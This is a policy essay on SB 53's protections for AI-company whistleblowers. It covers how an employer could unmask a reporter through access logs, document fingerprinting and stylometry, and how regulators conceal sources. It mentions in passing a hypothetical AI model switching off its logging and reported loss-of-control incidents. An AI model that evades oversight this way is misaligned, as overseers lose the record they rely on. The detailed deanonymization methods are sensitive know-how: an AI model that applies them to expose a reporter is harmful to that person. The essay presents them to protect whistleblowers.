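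The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial firms, receives roughly a thousand whistleblowing reports a year. It publishes the total and a breakdown of closed cases by result, such as whether it took significant action, used the information in its other work or found no sign of harm. Members of Parliament can therefore see roughly how often the regulator acts on a report or uses it. The regulator is judging its own performance, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

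The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. It can break tips down by type of allegation and place of origin with little risk of identifying a tipster, because most categories contain hundreds or thousands of tips. But even a large total can mislead. Two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips, over half the total. In California, one person who files repeatedly could account for every report in the count.

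The British law is the better model for California because it requires the regulator to report what it did, which matters however many reports it receives. Copying the American tables would be dangerous because a breakdown that is harmless with 25,000 tips could expose someone when there are only three.

California's Legislature has set minimum contents for a report before. Section 312.2 of the Business and Professions Code, as published by Justia, requires the Attorney General's report on professional licensing to include at least the number of cases that agencies referred to the office and the number that it rejected for filing. Legislators can compare the two figures and ask why the office turned cases away. SB 53 has no similar requirement.

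### Could the Legislature tell whether anyone acts on the reports?

The annual reports may reveal little about how the Attorney General handles insider reports unless the office volunteers the information. A one-sentence annual report, such as "The office reviewed three reports from covered employees," would arguably comply with SB 53. It would not show how many reports the office had received, how long they had gone unreviewed, whether anyone had investigated them or whether any of the employees who made them had lost their jobs. Legislators could see whether the Attorney General had sued an AI company, because lawsuits are usually public, but the office could take a report seriously without suing.

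Reporting only a total would fit poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Insiders may have some of the best evidence, since they can contradict what their companies tell the state. If most legislators receive only a one-page summary of that total, it will not help them decide what to change.

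The best argument for publishing only a total is that it protects insiders, and the example of the six developers shows that the risk is real. But the risk comes mainly from details about what people reported. The Attorney General could instead describe how the office handles reports, such as whether it reviewed every report within 60 days. Neither answer would reveal the subject of any report. A statement that it did would be true even if the office had received no reports, so a company could learn nothing from it about its own staff.

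Figures on results, such as "one investigation opened," would be useful to the Legislature but might warn a company that had not yet received a subpoena. The office could wait until an investigation closed before counting it. This would delay the evidence by a year or more, but the delay is reasonable if it avoids alerting the company and putting the insider at risk.

Legislators can also ask for more information in private. Either office may send them the underlying reports, and a committee can question officials about staffing and delays. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers at an October 2026 Assembly hearing on SB 53 questioned company executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, promised a package of new AI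 bills as soon as the Legislature was back in session. The first annual reports would be most useful while members are drafting those bills, but the deadline is loose, and much of that drafting may be over if the Attorney General takes until summer.

New laws could also make the figures harder to compare from year to year. In September, Newsom asked for advice on making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents," according to a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. The recommendations, published in November, would expand incident reporting. If the Legislature agrees, the Cal OES count could rise sharply in 2028 even if AI models behave no worse. To show a real trend, Cal OES would need to publish separate counts under the old and new definitions, which would leave smaller numbers in each row.

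The Attorney General's report could safely include more detail, however, if the law covered more companies. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations will address which companies count as frontier developers. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, these recommendations replaced an earlier plan to let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, so only the Legislature can now add companies. If it did, more insiders could report, and each count would reveal less about any one employer than it does with six companies and three reports.

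## How could an employer identify a reporter from what the report says?

An employer can compare what officials seem to know with its own records of who knew it. It rarely needs to see the report, because officials usually have to reveal part of its substance to investigate. Suppose the Attorney General's office asks the company in the hypothetical case for all drafts of its third-quarter summary that mention the logging tests. The request doesn't name the evaluator, and no official has broken a duty of secrecy. But the executive who removed the finding now knows roughly what someone told the state and can look up who saw the draft.

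An interview can reveal just as much. If investigators ask three employees what the executive said at a meeting, all three learn that someone has described the meeting, and they may tell others. A lawsuit reveals even more, because the state must set out the facts behind its claim.

The people who could have written a report make up its *candidate set*, which computer scientists call an anonymity set. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) uses the idea to show that anonymity is a matter of degree. In its invented example, an employee named Jane Doe reports her manager for pouring a toxin into a sink. One version of her report gives the manager's name, the date and the room. Another leaves out his name but places the event "after our group meeting." The second version is more dangerous to her because "our" places her among the group's five members, and if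 only she stayed behind after the meeting, it identifies her. A vaguer version, which says that somebody poured a liquid somewhere in the company, hides her among all the staff but gives an investigator nothing to check.

### SB 53 gives the employer a short list

A large AI company may have thousands of employees, but probably only a small share meet SB 53's definition of a covered employee. The others have less protection if they report, so an employer might reasonably suspect the covered employees first. It has more reason to if it learns that the state holds a covered employee report, for example from a reply to a records request or a small count in an annual report.

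The company may even have a list of these people. Section 1107.1(d), which FindLaw reproduces, requires a frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights. The developer can display a notice at work, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure that they all acknowledge it. A company that sends the notice only to covered employees has to decide who they are, and their signed acknowledgments then give it a list of the people most likely to use those rights. A company could avoid this problem by sending the notice to everyone, which would also help employees who aren't sure whether the law covers them.

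The narrow definition of a covered employee matters most when many people knew the fact in the report. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 60 of them covered, and its chief executive tells the whole staff that the company will skip a promised safety test. If the employer believes a covered employee told the state, it has 60 suspects instead of 3,000. The definition makes less difference in the evaluator's case, because only six people saw the draft.

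### Who knew, who looked and who was there

The employer will probably start by listing the people who learned about the deleted finding through their work, but it can't list everyone who heard about it from them. One of the six might have complained about the deletion to a friend on another team, who then called the hotline. The list can therefore help the employer narrow its search, but it is weak evidence that any particular person on it made the report.

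Records of who opened a document can be more precise. The US National Security Agency used such records in 2017 to find the source of a leaked report on Russian hacking, after The Intercept, a news site, gave the government a copy to check. According to an FBI affidavit, six people had printed the report, and the work computer of one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, showed email contact with the site. Winner had leaked the report, and a court sentenced her to 63 months in prison in 2018. But the email appeared to be a request for podcast transcripts, so an innocent colleague who had printed the report and sent a similar email would have looked just as guilty.

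A company can also make each copy of a document slightly different, so that a leaked copy reveals who received it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Two choices at each of six gaps give 2⁶ = 64 patterns, enough to give each of 60 employees a unique copy. An investigator who shows the company a copy that the insider supplied could therefore expose the insider, even after blacking out every name. The investigator can avoid this by describing the document in their own words.

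Meetings also leave records, such as calendar invitations and video call participant lists. A remark the executive made aloud may narrow the list of possible reporters more than the draft does, because a colleague can forward a draft but can only repeat a remark from memory. If investigators quote him exactly, he will think about who was listening closely or taking notes.

Timing is usually a weaker clue in a state investigation than in a press leak, because a newspaper may publish within days of receiving a document, while the Attorney General may take months to contact a company. But the facts in a request can still suggest the earliest date of the report. If investigators ask about a summary the company filed on October 1, someone probably reported it after that date, so an employee who left in August is an unlikely source.

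Gaps in a reporter's knowledge can also help an employer identify her. Suppose the executive made a second deletion the next day and told only two of the six people. If the state asks about the first deletion but not the second, he may suspect the four he didn't tell. Investigators can reduce this risk by asking about the whole document instead of listing the problems they already know about.

AI makes it much easier to combine these clues. When a news article reveals internal information about OpenAI, the company's security staff reportedly give the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The tool then suggests files or channels that contain the information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays this account from The Information, which relied on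 one person familiar with the matter, and notes it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The account concerns leaks to the press, but the method would work equally well on a letter from the Attorney General, because it needs only a description of what the outsider knows.

The evidence is firmer for Meta, which confirmed to The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to fire more. It did not explain how it had found them. Neither company is known to have used these methods to look for someone who had reported to California under SB 53.

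### When the reporter has already complained at work

*The Whistleblower Project*, a guide from the Society of Professional Journalists, says that more than 95% of insiders try to solve a problem inside the company before they go to anyone else. It warns that their "fingerprints are already on the information" when they go outside.

Tyler Shultz was in this position at Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In March 2014 he wrote to New York State's health department under a false name to complain about how the company handled proficiency testing, which checks that a laboratory's results are accurate. An official replied that the practice he described would be a form of cheating. The next month, using his own name, he raised his concerns about the company's testing with its chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy sent him a scathing reply,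 and he resigned.

The false name did not protect him for long. In 2015 Theranos came to suspect that he was a source for a Wall Street Journal reporter, and its lawyers confronted him at the home of his grandfather, who sat on the company's board. His parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, but he refused to sign the statements the company wanted. Theranos closed in 2018, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. His case shows why a false name is weak protection for someone who has already raised similar concerns with the boss, because anyone who hears the allegation will suspect that person first. It doesn't show that the state revealed his identity.

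SB 53 is meant to let people complain internally without taking that risk. Under section 1107.1(e), a large frontier developer must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. The developer must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a disclosure alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer does not have to share it with that person.

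Suppose the evaluator uses this channel in October to report the missing finding. The company replies in November that someone cut the finding to save space, so she writes to the Attorney General. When the state asks for the drafts the following spring, any officer who read the October complaint can see that the request concerns the same deletion. The officer doesn't know who wrote the complaint, but can reasonably guess that the same person contacted the state. The officer also has a sample of that person's writing and knows that they had noticed the deletion by October.

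The exception for accused officers helps the reporter only a little. The company doesn't have to show the complaint to the accused executive, but the exception doesn't expressly forbid the company to show it to him in some other way. His fellow officers still receive it, and they may be his friends. If he is a senior manager but not an officer or director, neither the quarterly sharing rule nor the exception applies to him.

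The monthly updates create another risk, because the company needs a way to reach a reporter whose name it doesn't know. It might use a website where she logs in to read replies. If the site runs on the company's own network, the company may record which device she used and when. Follow-up questions are also risky, since each answer gives the company more facts and another sample of her writing.

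She could avoid these risks by going directly to the state, but reporting internally may get the problem fixed faster. If she does both, she can write the second report from scratch and leave out details that appear only in the first. She should also tell the Attorney General's office about the internal complaint so that officials can avoid repeating its details.

### Narrowing 60 people to three

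The following numbers are all hypothetical. The company has 60 covered employees. The Attorney General's letter shows that someone told the state about four things: the test result, its appearance in the draft, a meeting where the executive objected to it, and its absence from the summary the company filed. The executive checks who had access to each.

| Clue | Covered employees who fit this clue | Covered employees who fit this clue and all those above |
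|---|---|---|
| Is a covered employee | 60 | 60 |
| Knew the test result | 15 | 15 |
| Opened the draft | 6 | 6 |
| Attended the meeting | 8 | 4 |
| Opened the filed summary | 10 | 3 |

Three people fit every clue: the evaluator, a colleague who drafted the summary and the manager of the testing team.

The executive might instead multiply together the fractions of covered employees who fit each clue. A quarter knew the result and a tenth opened the draft, so he might expect one in 40 to have done both. Applying all four fractions to the 60 covered employees gives 60 × 15/60 × 6/60 × 8/60 × 10/60, or about 0.03 people. On that calculation, it would be very unlikely for even one innocent person to fit all the clues, so he would feel almost certain that the first person he found who did was the reporter.

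The table shows that three people fit, about 90 times as many as he calculated, and at least two of them did not write the report. Multiplying works only if the clues are independent, meaning that a person who fits one is no more likely than anyone else to fit the others. Here the clues are linked because all three people worked on the summary, which gave them ordinary reasons to know the result, open the draft, attend the meeting and check the final version. Once the executive knows that someone worked on the summary, he learns little more from the other clues.

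He may then choose among the three for bad reasons. Suppose the colleague who drafted the summary argued with him at the meeting, and he thinks this makes the colleague three times as likely as either of the others to have gone to the state. If there is also a 25% chance that someone else wrote the report, such as a friend who heard the story at lunch, the colleague's probability is 0.75 × 3/5, or 45%. The evaluator and the manager are each at 0.75 × 1/5, or 15%.

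The colleague is now the leading suspect by a wide margin, but he probably did not write the letter. The evaluator wrote it, and she said nothing at the meeting. An employer that punished the leading suspect would punish someone who had only disagreed openly, which a company should want its safety staff to do. The evaluator would have to let this happen or give up her anonymity to stop it.

The search can also exclude the reporter from the start. An assistant who formatted the summary would know about the deletion but might not be a covered employee, so the executive would never consider her. If she wrote the report, the executive's short list of suspects could look convincing without including her.

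### Can software recognize how someone writes?

The executive may obtain some of the evaluator's own words from a court filing that quotes her or from her earlier complaint through the internal channel. Her employer can compare them with years of her emails and messages. Software that identifies authors looks for habits such as favorite words, sentence structure and recurring mistakes. Staufer and colleagues' Jane Doe example misspells "receptacle" and puts the date before the place. The misspelling could point to one employee, and the word order could point to a native speaker of German or Dutch.

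Their 2024 tool was an early attempt to protect whistleblowers from this kind of analysis. It flags risky words, lets the whistleblower adjust the level of risk, and replaces or removes details accordingly. A language model then paraphrases the result in a neutral style. In a test on film reviews by 62 people, close to the number of covered employees in the example (60), the tool reduced an authorship program's accuracy in identifying the reviewer from 98.81% to 31.22%.

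That is a large improvement, but the program could still identify the writer about 19 times as often as random guessing among 62 people, which would be right only 1.6% of the time. The rewritten reviews also kept at most 73.1% of their original meaning on a standard measure of similarity between texts. A small change in meaning does little harm in a film review, but it could ruin an account of how a model switched off its logging. Developers have since had two years to improve both the programs that identify authors and those that disguise them.

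A more recent study, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), is closer to the problem of picking one member out of a safety team. It tests whether people and language models can tell who wrote a scientific text when the candidates are experts in closely related fields. Human researchers' first choice was right 11% of the time, while the language models reached 42% under the same conditions. At that accuracy, an employer that relied on a model's first choice would still accuse the wrong person more often than not.

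Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined the two approaches. They built a system in which a language model reasons about measurements of writing style, and report that it attributed news articles with high accuracy. They also used the system's explanation for each attribution as instructions for rewriting the text, which made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

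An insider could use such a tool before sending a report, but she should not run it on her employer's systems. Staff at AI companies often use their own company's models at work, and the company may keep a copy of what they type. Her employer might then find her original draft more easily than the report itself.

Rewriting a report also doesn't hide facts that only a few people knew. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. Officials who black out a name, job title and email address may likewise leave in most of what identifies an insider. Tianshi Li (2026), cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), used AI agents to re-identify participants in a set of interviews collected by Anthropic.

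The evaluator's writing style puts her at less risk than the content of her report. The executive can narrow 60 people to three without seeing her writing, and software might then help him choose among them by comparing writing styles. Officials can prevent that comparison by never quoting her, but they still have to investigate what she told them.

### How nuclear regulators handle the problem

California has not published instructions for investigating an AI insider's report without revealing who wrote it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has faced the same problem for decades. Like AI insiders, many of its informants work in small technical teams, and their employers have good records of who did what.

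According to the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a company representative will occasionally work out who complained from the wording of the agency's letter and ask for permission to contact that person. Staff should reply that the agency will neither confirm nor deny that anyone came to it, and that the company may talk to anyone it needs to. They have to give the same answer when a company guesses wrong, because if they denied wrong guesses, a refusal to comment would confirm a right one.

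The simplest precaution is to rewrite the allegation. NRC staff normally send the company a summary in their own words instead of the informant's letter, and leave out anything that could identify the informant. This removes clues from the informant's writing style and from marked copies of documents. However, a vague summary may let the company answer an easier question than the one the informant raised.

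Sometimes no summary is both safe and useful. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) tells staff that they should generally not ask the company to look into an allegation if the company would need details that could expose the informant. The same applies if the allegation concerns senior managers who would normally receive the request, as it might in the evaluator's case. The NRC can send its own inspectors instead. It prefers to ask the company whenever it can, because inspections take more of the agency's time and the company has ready access to the people, equipment and documents involved.

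If an allegation raises what the NRC calls an overriding safety issue, however, staff will normally contact the company even if the details could expose the informant. An official who believed that an AI model posed an immediate threat to life would probably do the same, and should. The NRC also lets its investigators disclose an informant's identity when they judge it necessary to pursue deliberate wrongdoing. The evaluator accuses an executive of misleading the state, so even these detailed rules would not guarantee her confidentiality.

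### Hiding one question among many

An inspection can hide the subject of a complaint if it covers more than the complaint. The NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002) tells inspectors to start close to the problem, but not so close that they appear to be looking for it. They should interview as many people connected with the area as possible, preferably one at a time. They may interview the informant only if a routine inspection would have included that person. Their report should not mention that a complaint prompted the visit.

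According to the procedure, these methods have limits. If inspectors take an unusual interest in one part of a plant, the company may suspect a complaint anyway. Longer inspections also take more staff time, and inspectors may have to close some cases because they lack the information to reach a definite conclusion.

California would find the method harder to copy. Nuclear inspectors visit plants routinely, so another visit does not necessarily mean that anyone complained. SB 53 does not set up routine inspections of AI companies by either state office, so almost any visit or demand for documents will look unusual.

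The Attorney General could partly protect the reporter by sending the same request to every large developer. Suppose there are six, and each has filed four summaries in the past year, with five drafts of each. The office would receive 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 drafts, when it needed only the five drafts of one summary. The executive would still worry about his deletion, but he could no longer assume from the request that someone had reported it.

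Lawyers and technical staff must read at least some of the extra 115 drafts for the exercise to be believable, and five companies that no one has accused must find and hand over sensitive documents. Any of them might challenge the demand in court as too broad, which would delay the investigation. The office could spread the burden by asking for drafts every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Yearly requests would be something like the nuclear agency's routine visits, and the office might find deletions that no insider had reported.

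Asking only the evaluator's employer for a wide range of documents would take less work and be harder to challenge, but it would protect her less because the company would know that the state had singled it out.

### Waiting, or finding another source

Clues that depend on timing become weaker if the state waits. After six months, more people will have read the summary, some of the original six may have left, and the executive will find it harder to connect the request with an argument at a meeting. An investigator might also wait until the company files its next summary, so that a request for both looks like an ordinary comparison.

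Delaying the investigation can lose evidence, because witnesses forget and companies delete old messages and logs on a schedule. Meanwhile, the model may remain in use with the problem unsolved. The state may also run out of time to sue. SB 53 sets no deadline for suits over its penalties, but California's general limit for suits to collect a statutory penalty for the state is one year. If a court applied that limit from the day the company filed the misleading summary, a six-month delay would use up half of it.

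A better solution is to find the same fact in another source. An outside firm that tested the model might have seen it switch off its logging, or the company's own published safety documents might conflict with its summary. Investigators could then ask about that evidence without mentioning the evaluator's letter. Even if the executive suspected an insider, that evidence would offer another explanation for the request.

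Searching for another source takes time and may fail, because a deleted paragraph might exist only in the company's files. Every outsider investigators contact also learns something about the case and could warn the company. If the state finds an outside source, it may shift suspicion onto that person. Officials could then protect the evaluator while exposing a contractor, whom neither whistleblower law covers.

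Officials can choose better among these methods if they ask the insider first. She knows who else had the information, whether she complained internally and which details would identify her. NRC staff try to tell an informant before they send a company a request about the allegation. If they can reach the informant only by letter, they wait a reasonable time, such as 10 to 14 days, for an objection, though they may go ahead despite one. SB 53 does not require officials to consult the insider first, but nothing in it prevents the Attorney General from doing so.

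The evaluator might explain that only three people fit everything in her letter, but that 15 knew the test result. Investigators could then begin by asking for all results from that quarter's tests and leave the draft and the meeting for later. The executive would have 15 suspects instead of three. But the company might hand over only the test results, and the state would have to decide how long to wait before asking for the drafts.

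## Does the law stop an employer from hunting for the reporter?

SB 53 does not expressly ban an employer from trying to find out who reported. It bans a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for reporting to the authorities, and it also bans policies that prevent such reports. The executive in the hypothetical case could have his security staff check who opened the draft, and he would probably break no law until he acted on what they found. The insider's best counterargument is that a hunt is itself a way of preventing reports, but no California court appears to have decided this question.

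### Can a leak investigation "prevent" a report?

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. If staff know that their company traces everyone who passes information outside, an engineer who expects to be found may never call the hotline, so the policy could silence her as effectively as a gag clause. The section also requires judges to consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant an early injunction, which suggests that the Legislature cared about deterrence as well as formal bans.

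The closest precedent is a federal case against HomeStreet, a Seattle financial company. After the SEC asked HomeStreet for accounting documents in April 2015, the company assumed that someone had complained and tried to find out who, according to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017). SEC Actions' *SEC Settles Another Action Involving Whistleblowers* reports that a former executive had repeatedly told the company he was not the whistleblower, but that HomeStreet asked his lawyer several more times before paying his legal bill. The SEC found that the company had broken a rule against impeding communication with the agency. HomeStreet agreed to pay $500,000 without admitting or denying the findings, though that sum also covered accounting violations and severance agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower awards.

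An AI company would reply that "prevent," the word in section 1107.1(a), is stronger than the federal rule's "impede." The evaluator had already sent her letter, so the later hunt did not prevent it. The federal rule also covers any action that impedes a report, while section 1107.1(a) covers rules, regulations, policies and contracts. One executive's request to the security team is not obviously any of these.

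A long dispute over Google's secrecy rules raised a similar question but did not settle it. Workers sued under several laws, including section 1102.5, which bans policies "preventing" employees from reporting violations. They objected partly to a program called Stopleaks. The lawsuit alleged, 9to5Google reported, that employees had to report leaks to the program and that a team investigated every one. Google stated in its rules that they did not limit anyone's right to tell government agencies about violations of law, but the workers argued that the company's enforcement made this promise meaningless.

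The California Court of Appeal let the claims go forward in *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020), but it decided only that federal labor law did not displace them. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2022) then denied the workers an early win on most claims, finding that they had not shown the documents behind those claims to be unlawful on their face. On working conditions, it counted the promise about government agencies in Google's favor. The parties settled for $27 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023), so no court ruled on whether investigating leaks can prevent whistleblowing.

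A general program for investigating leaks would therefore probably survive a challenge under SB 53 if it truly exempts reports to the authorities, but a standing practice of tracing people who go to the state probably would not. The outcome for a single hunt is harder to predict. The law's wording favors the company, although a judge might find a "policy" if a senior executive ordered the hunt and the security team treated it as routine.

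The insider has a better argument if the company searches the login records of its own internal channel to find out who made a report. SB 53 says covered employees "may anonymously disclose" information through that channel, so a company that uses it to identify them is arguably not providing the anonymous channel the law requires.

### Good reasons to investigate

An AI company has to investigate some leaks. If someone copies a model's weights, a rival or a hostile government could run the model without its safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including theft by insiders. Companies may also protect trade secrets, such as training methods. A ban on all leak investigations would make weights and trade secrets easier to steal.

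The event that prompted a search helps show its purpose. If the weights have left the company's network, the security team has good reason to ask who moved them. If the Attorney General has written to ask for drafts of a risk summary, that doesn't suggest a theft, so a search that starts with the letter looks like an attempt to identify a witness. The company can also limit a genuine security inquiry by leaving employees' contact with government agencies out of its scope and keeping the results from any manager who might be accused in the report.

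A company could also sue the unknown person for breaking a confidentiality agreement and ask a court to order a website or email provider to name them. Proskauer's *Glassdoor, Inc. v. Superior Court, 9 Cal. App. 5th 623 (2017)* describes how the software developer Machine Zone tried to get the name of a former employee who had posted an anonymous review of the company. The California Court of Appeal refused because Machine Zone had not made an initial showing that the review disclosed confidential information. A company that sued over a protected report to the Attorney General would have a more basic problem, because section 1107.1(a) forbids it to enforce a contract that prevents the report.

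Trade secrets also matter if the company punishes the reporter. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating trade secret confidentiality. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so the evaluator's employer could not justify dismissing her by saying that her letter to the Attorney General described a secret test. It could still object if she had sent the same description to a journalist.

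### After the company identifies her

Once the company acts against the evaluator, she can sue under section 1107.1. She must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never reported. Justia's 2005 edition of the code already contains the same test for claims under section 1102.5.

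Suppose the company lays the reporter off two months after the Attorney General's request. If the jury thinks it 55% likely that her report contributed to the layoff, she has met her burden of proof. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have laid her off anyway. If the jury thinks that only 60% likely, the company loses. Courts do not set a percentage for clear and convincing evidence, but the company's account has to be highly probable.

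A hunt can complicate the second step if it turns up other misconduct. Investigators might find that the evaluator once emailed a test log to her personal account, and the company might say that it dismisses everyone who does this. She would answer that this reason is not "independent," because nobody would have looked at her email if she had not reported. The company would have a much stronger case if a routine scan had caught the email before her letter.

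Direct questions create a similar problem. If the executive asks all six people who saw the draft whether they went to the state, the five who didn't can truthfully say no. The evaluator has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. If she lied and the company dismissed her for dishonesty, she could argue that the lie was inseparable from the report. A judge might be sympathetic, but the evaluator would be safer declining to answer and calling a lawyer.

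Section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee ask for an injunction, such as an order to give her job back, while her lawsuit continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the company may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

The same provision might stop a hunt before it succeeds. Because it refers to "a covered employee," someone other than the reporter could go to court. A colleague could argue that the hunt prevents him from making his own report, and the evaluator could stay silent. But the colleague would have to persuade the judge that a hunt can "prevent" a disclosure.

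The court may order the company to pay a successful plaintiff's attorney's fees. That helps an employee who can find a lawyer willing to wait for payment, but not someone who spends heavily resisting the company's search for the reporter and never sues. Tyler Shultz's parents would have recovered none of their legal costs from Theranos under this rule.

The rest of the remedy is less clear. Luskin objects in Tech Policy Press that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or compensatory damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, advising employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, assumes that employees can seek damages. SB 53 preserves other remedies, so the evaluator could also sue under section 1102.5, which adds a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to her. Each penalty would be at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual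 revenue.

### When the employer denies knowing

An employer cannot retaliate for a report that it does not know about or suspect. If the evaluator kept her name from the company, the executive can testify that he did not know who wrote to the state and that the layoff was about money. The secrecy that protected her then makes retaliation harder to prove in court.

The hunt may produce the proof the evaluator lacks, because requests to the security team, searches of access logs and messages about suspects all show what the executive believed and when. A cautious company lawyer would therefore tell him not to look, which would also protect the evaluator. She would be worse off if he worked out who reported without leaving a written record. She would then have to rely on weaker evidence, such as timing or better treatment of colleagues with similar records.

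Section 1102.5 makes her task a little easier. According to FindLaw's text, it also forbids retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information." She only has to prove that the executive believed this, not that he knew it.

Even what the employer believed may be hard to establish. If three people fit the clues and the employer dismisses all three to be safe, he might say he thought each was probably innocent. A court would be unlikely to accept this, since it would reward him for punishing more people. The words "may disclose" help the employees somewhat, although they most naturally describe a future report that the employer fears.

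### If the company punishes the wrong person

The colleague who drafted the summary and argued with the executive is the leading suspect, but he told the state nothing. Section 1102.5 probably covers him. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, says the law protects people whom an employer wrongly takes for whistleblowers. The statute's wording fits this reading slightly awkwardly, because it also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that "the information" discloses a violation, and a wrongly suspected employee may have no information. The state's reading makes more sense, since the words about an employer's belief would otherwise do little for employees who are wrongly suspected.

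The section also bars retaliation against a relative of an actual or suspected whistleblower, such as a spouse who works at the same company. It treats some companies as the employer of workers they get through a staffing agency, so a temporary worker may have a claim that an independent contractor lacks.

SB 53's wording is less helpful to the colleague. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, and he disclosed none. The Legislature knew of section 1102.5, which SB 53 cites twice, but left out that section's phrase about the employer's belief. The company's burden of proof also refers to what would have happened if the employee "had not engaged" in protected activity, which assumes that the employee did.

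The wrongly suspected employee could answer that motive is what matters, and that the executive's motive was to punish him "for disclosing". Dismissing an innocent suspect frightens other employees as much as dismissing the real reporter, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally. The argument is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it. This gap in SB 53's protection matters when the report concerns a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, because section 1102.5 does not apply to such a report.

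| Whom the company punishes | Report alleges a violation of law | Report warns of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee who reported | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
| Covered employee wrongly suspected | Section 1102.5, perhaps 1107.1 | Perhaps section 1107.1 |
| Any other employee, whether the reporter or wrongly suspected | Section 1102.5 | Neither |

### Barclays and the anonymous letters

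Regulators in Britain and New York have imposed penalties over a failed hunt for an anonymous reporter. In June 2016 Barclays, a British bank, received two anonymous letters criticizing its recruitment of a senior employee and the role of its chief executive, Jes Staley. The first was purportedly from a shareholder and the second purportedly from employees. *Final Notice* (2018), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the chronology.

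Staley asked the bank's security team on June 28 to identify the author of the first letter. Senior colleagues advised him the next day not to, and he stopped. On July 8 he misunderstood an update from the compliance department to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing, and he soon restarted the search without telling compliance. Contacts in the United States found out when and where someone had bought the postage and what it cost. The security team then sought video of the purchase but could not get it, and never identified the author.

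The two British regulators, one of which is part of the Bank of England, fined Staley a combined £642,430, according to the Bank. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000. New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million in December 2018, as the BBC reported in *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

Both penalties relied on broad powers over banks and the people who run them, not on a general ban on unmasking whistleblowers. The British regulators found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, mainly because he had a conflict of interest and should have left the investigation to compliance. New York's case concerned the governance and controls of the bank's whistleblowing program, according to Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018). California does not license AI executives, so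 if the executive in the hypothetical case ran the same search and failed to identify the reporter, the state would have no similar rule to use against him.

Until the end of 2020, the British regulators also required Barclays to report each year any attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. California could adopt the same requirement with little effort. A company that had to disclose such attempts to the Attorney General would have to be ready to justify them.

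### The European Union's identity rules

European law protects the reporter's identity directly. Article 16 of the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires member states to ensure that only the authorized staff who handle a report learn who made it, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The rule also protects any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce the identity, and it covers companies' internal channels as well as government offices. An exception allows disclosure when the law requires it for an official investigation or a court case, but the reporter must normally get a warning and written reasons first.

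Article 23 requires penalties for people and companies that breach this confidentiality, and for those that "hinder or attempt to hinder" reporting. If a compliance officer in Europe gave the executive the evaluator's name, or a description of her complaint that identified her, both the officer and the company could face a penalty even if nobody punished her. The directive does not expressly forbid the executive from working out her name from facts he already has, but prosecutors could call his search an attempt to hinder reporting, and they would not have to show that it had stopped a report.

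The directive also eases the problem of proving what the employer knew. Someone who reported anonymously keeps full protection if the employer later identifies and punishes her. Once she shows that she reported and suffered harm at work, the court must presume retaliation, and whoever harmed her has to justify the action. In California, the evaluator has to prove the link between her report and her dismissal before the burden moves to the company.

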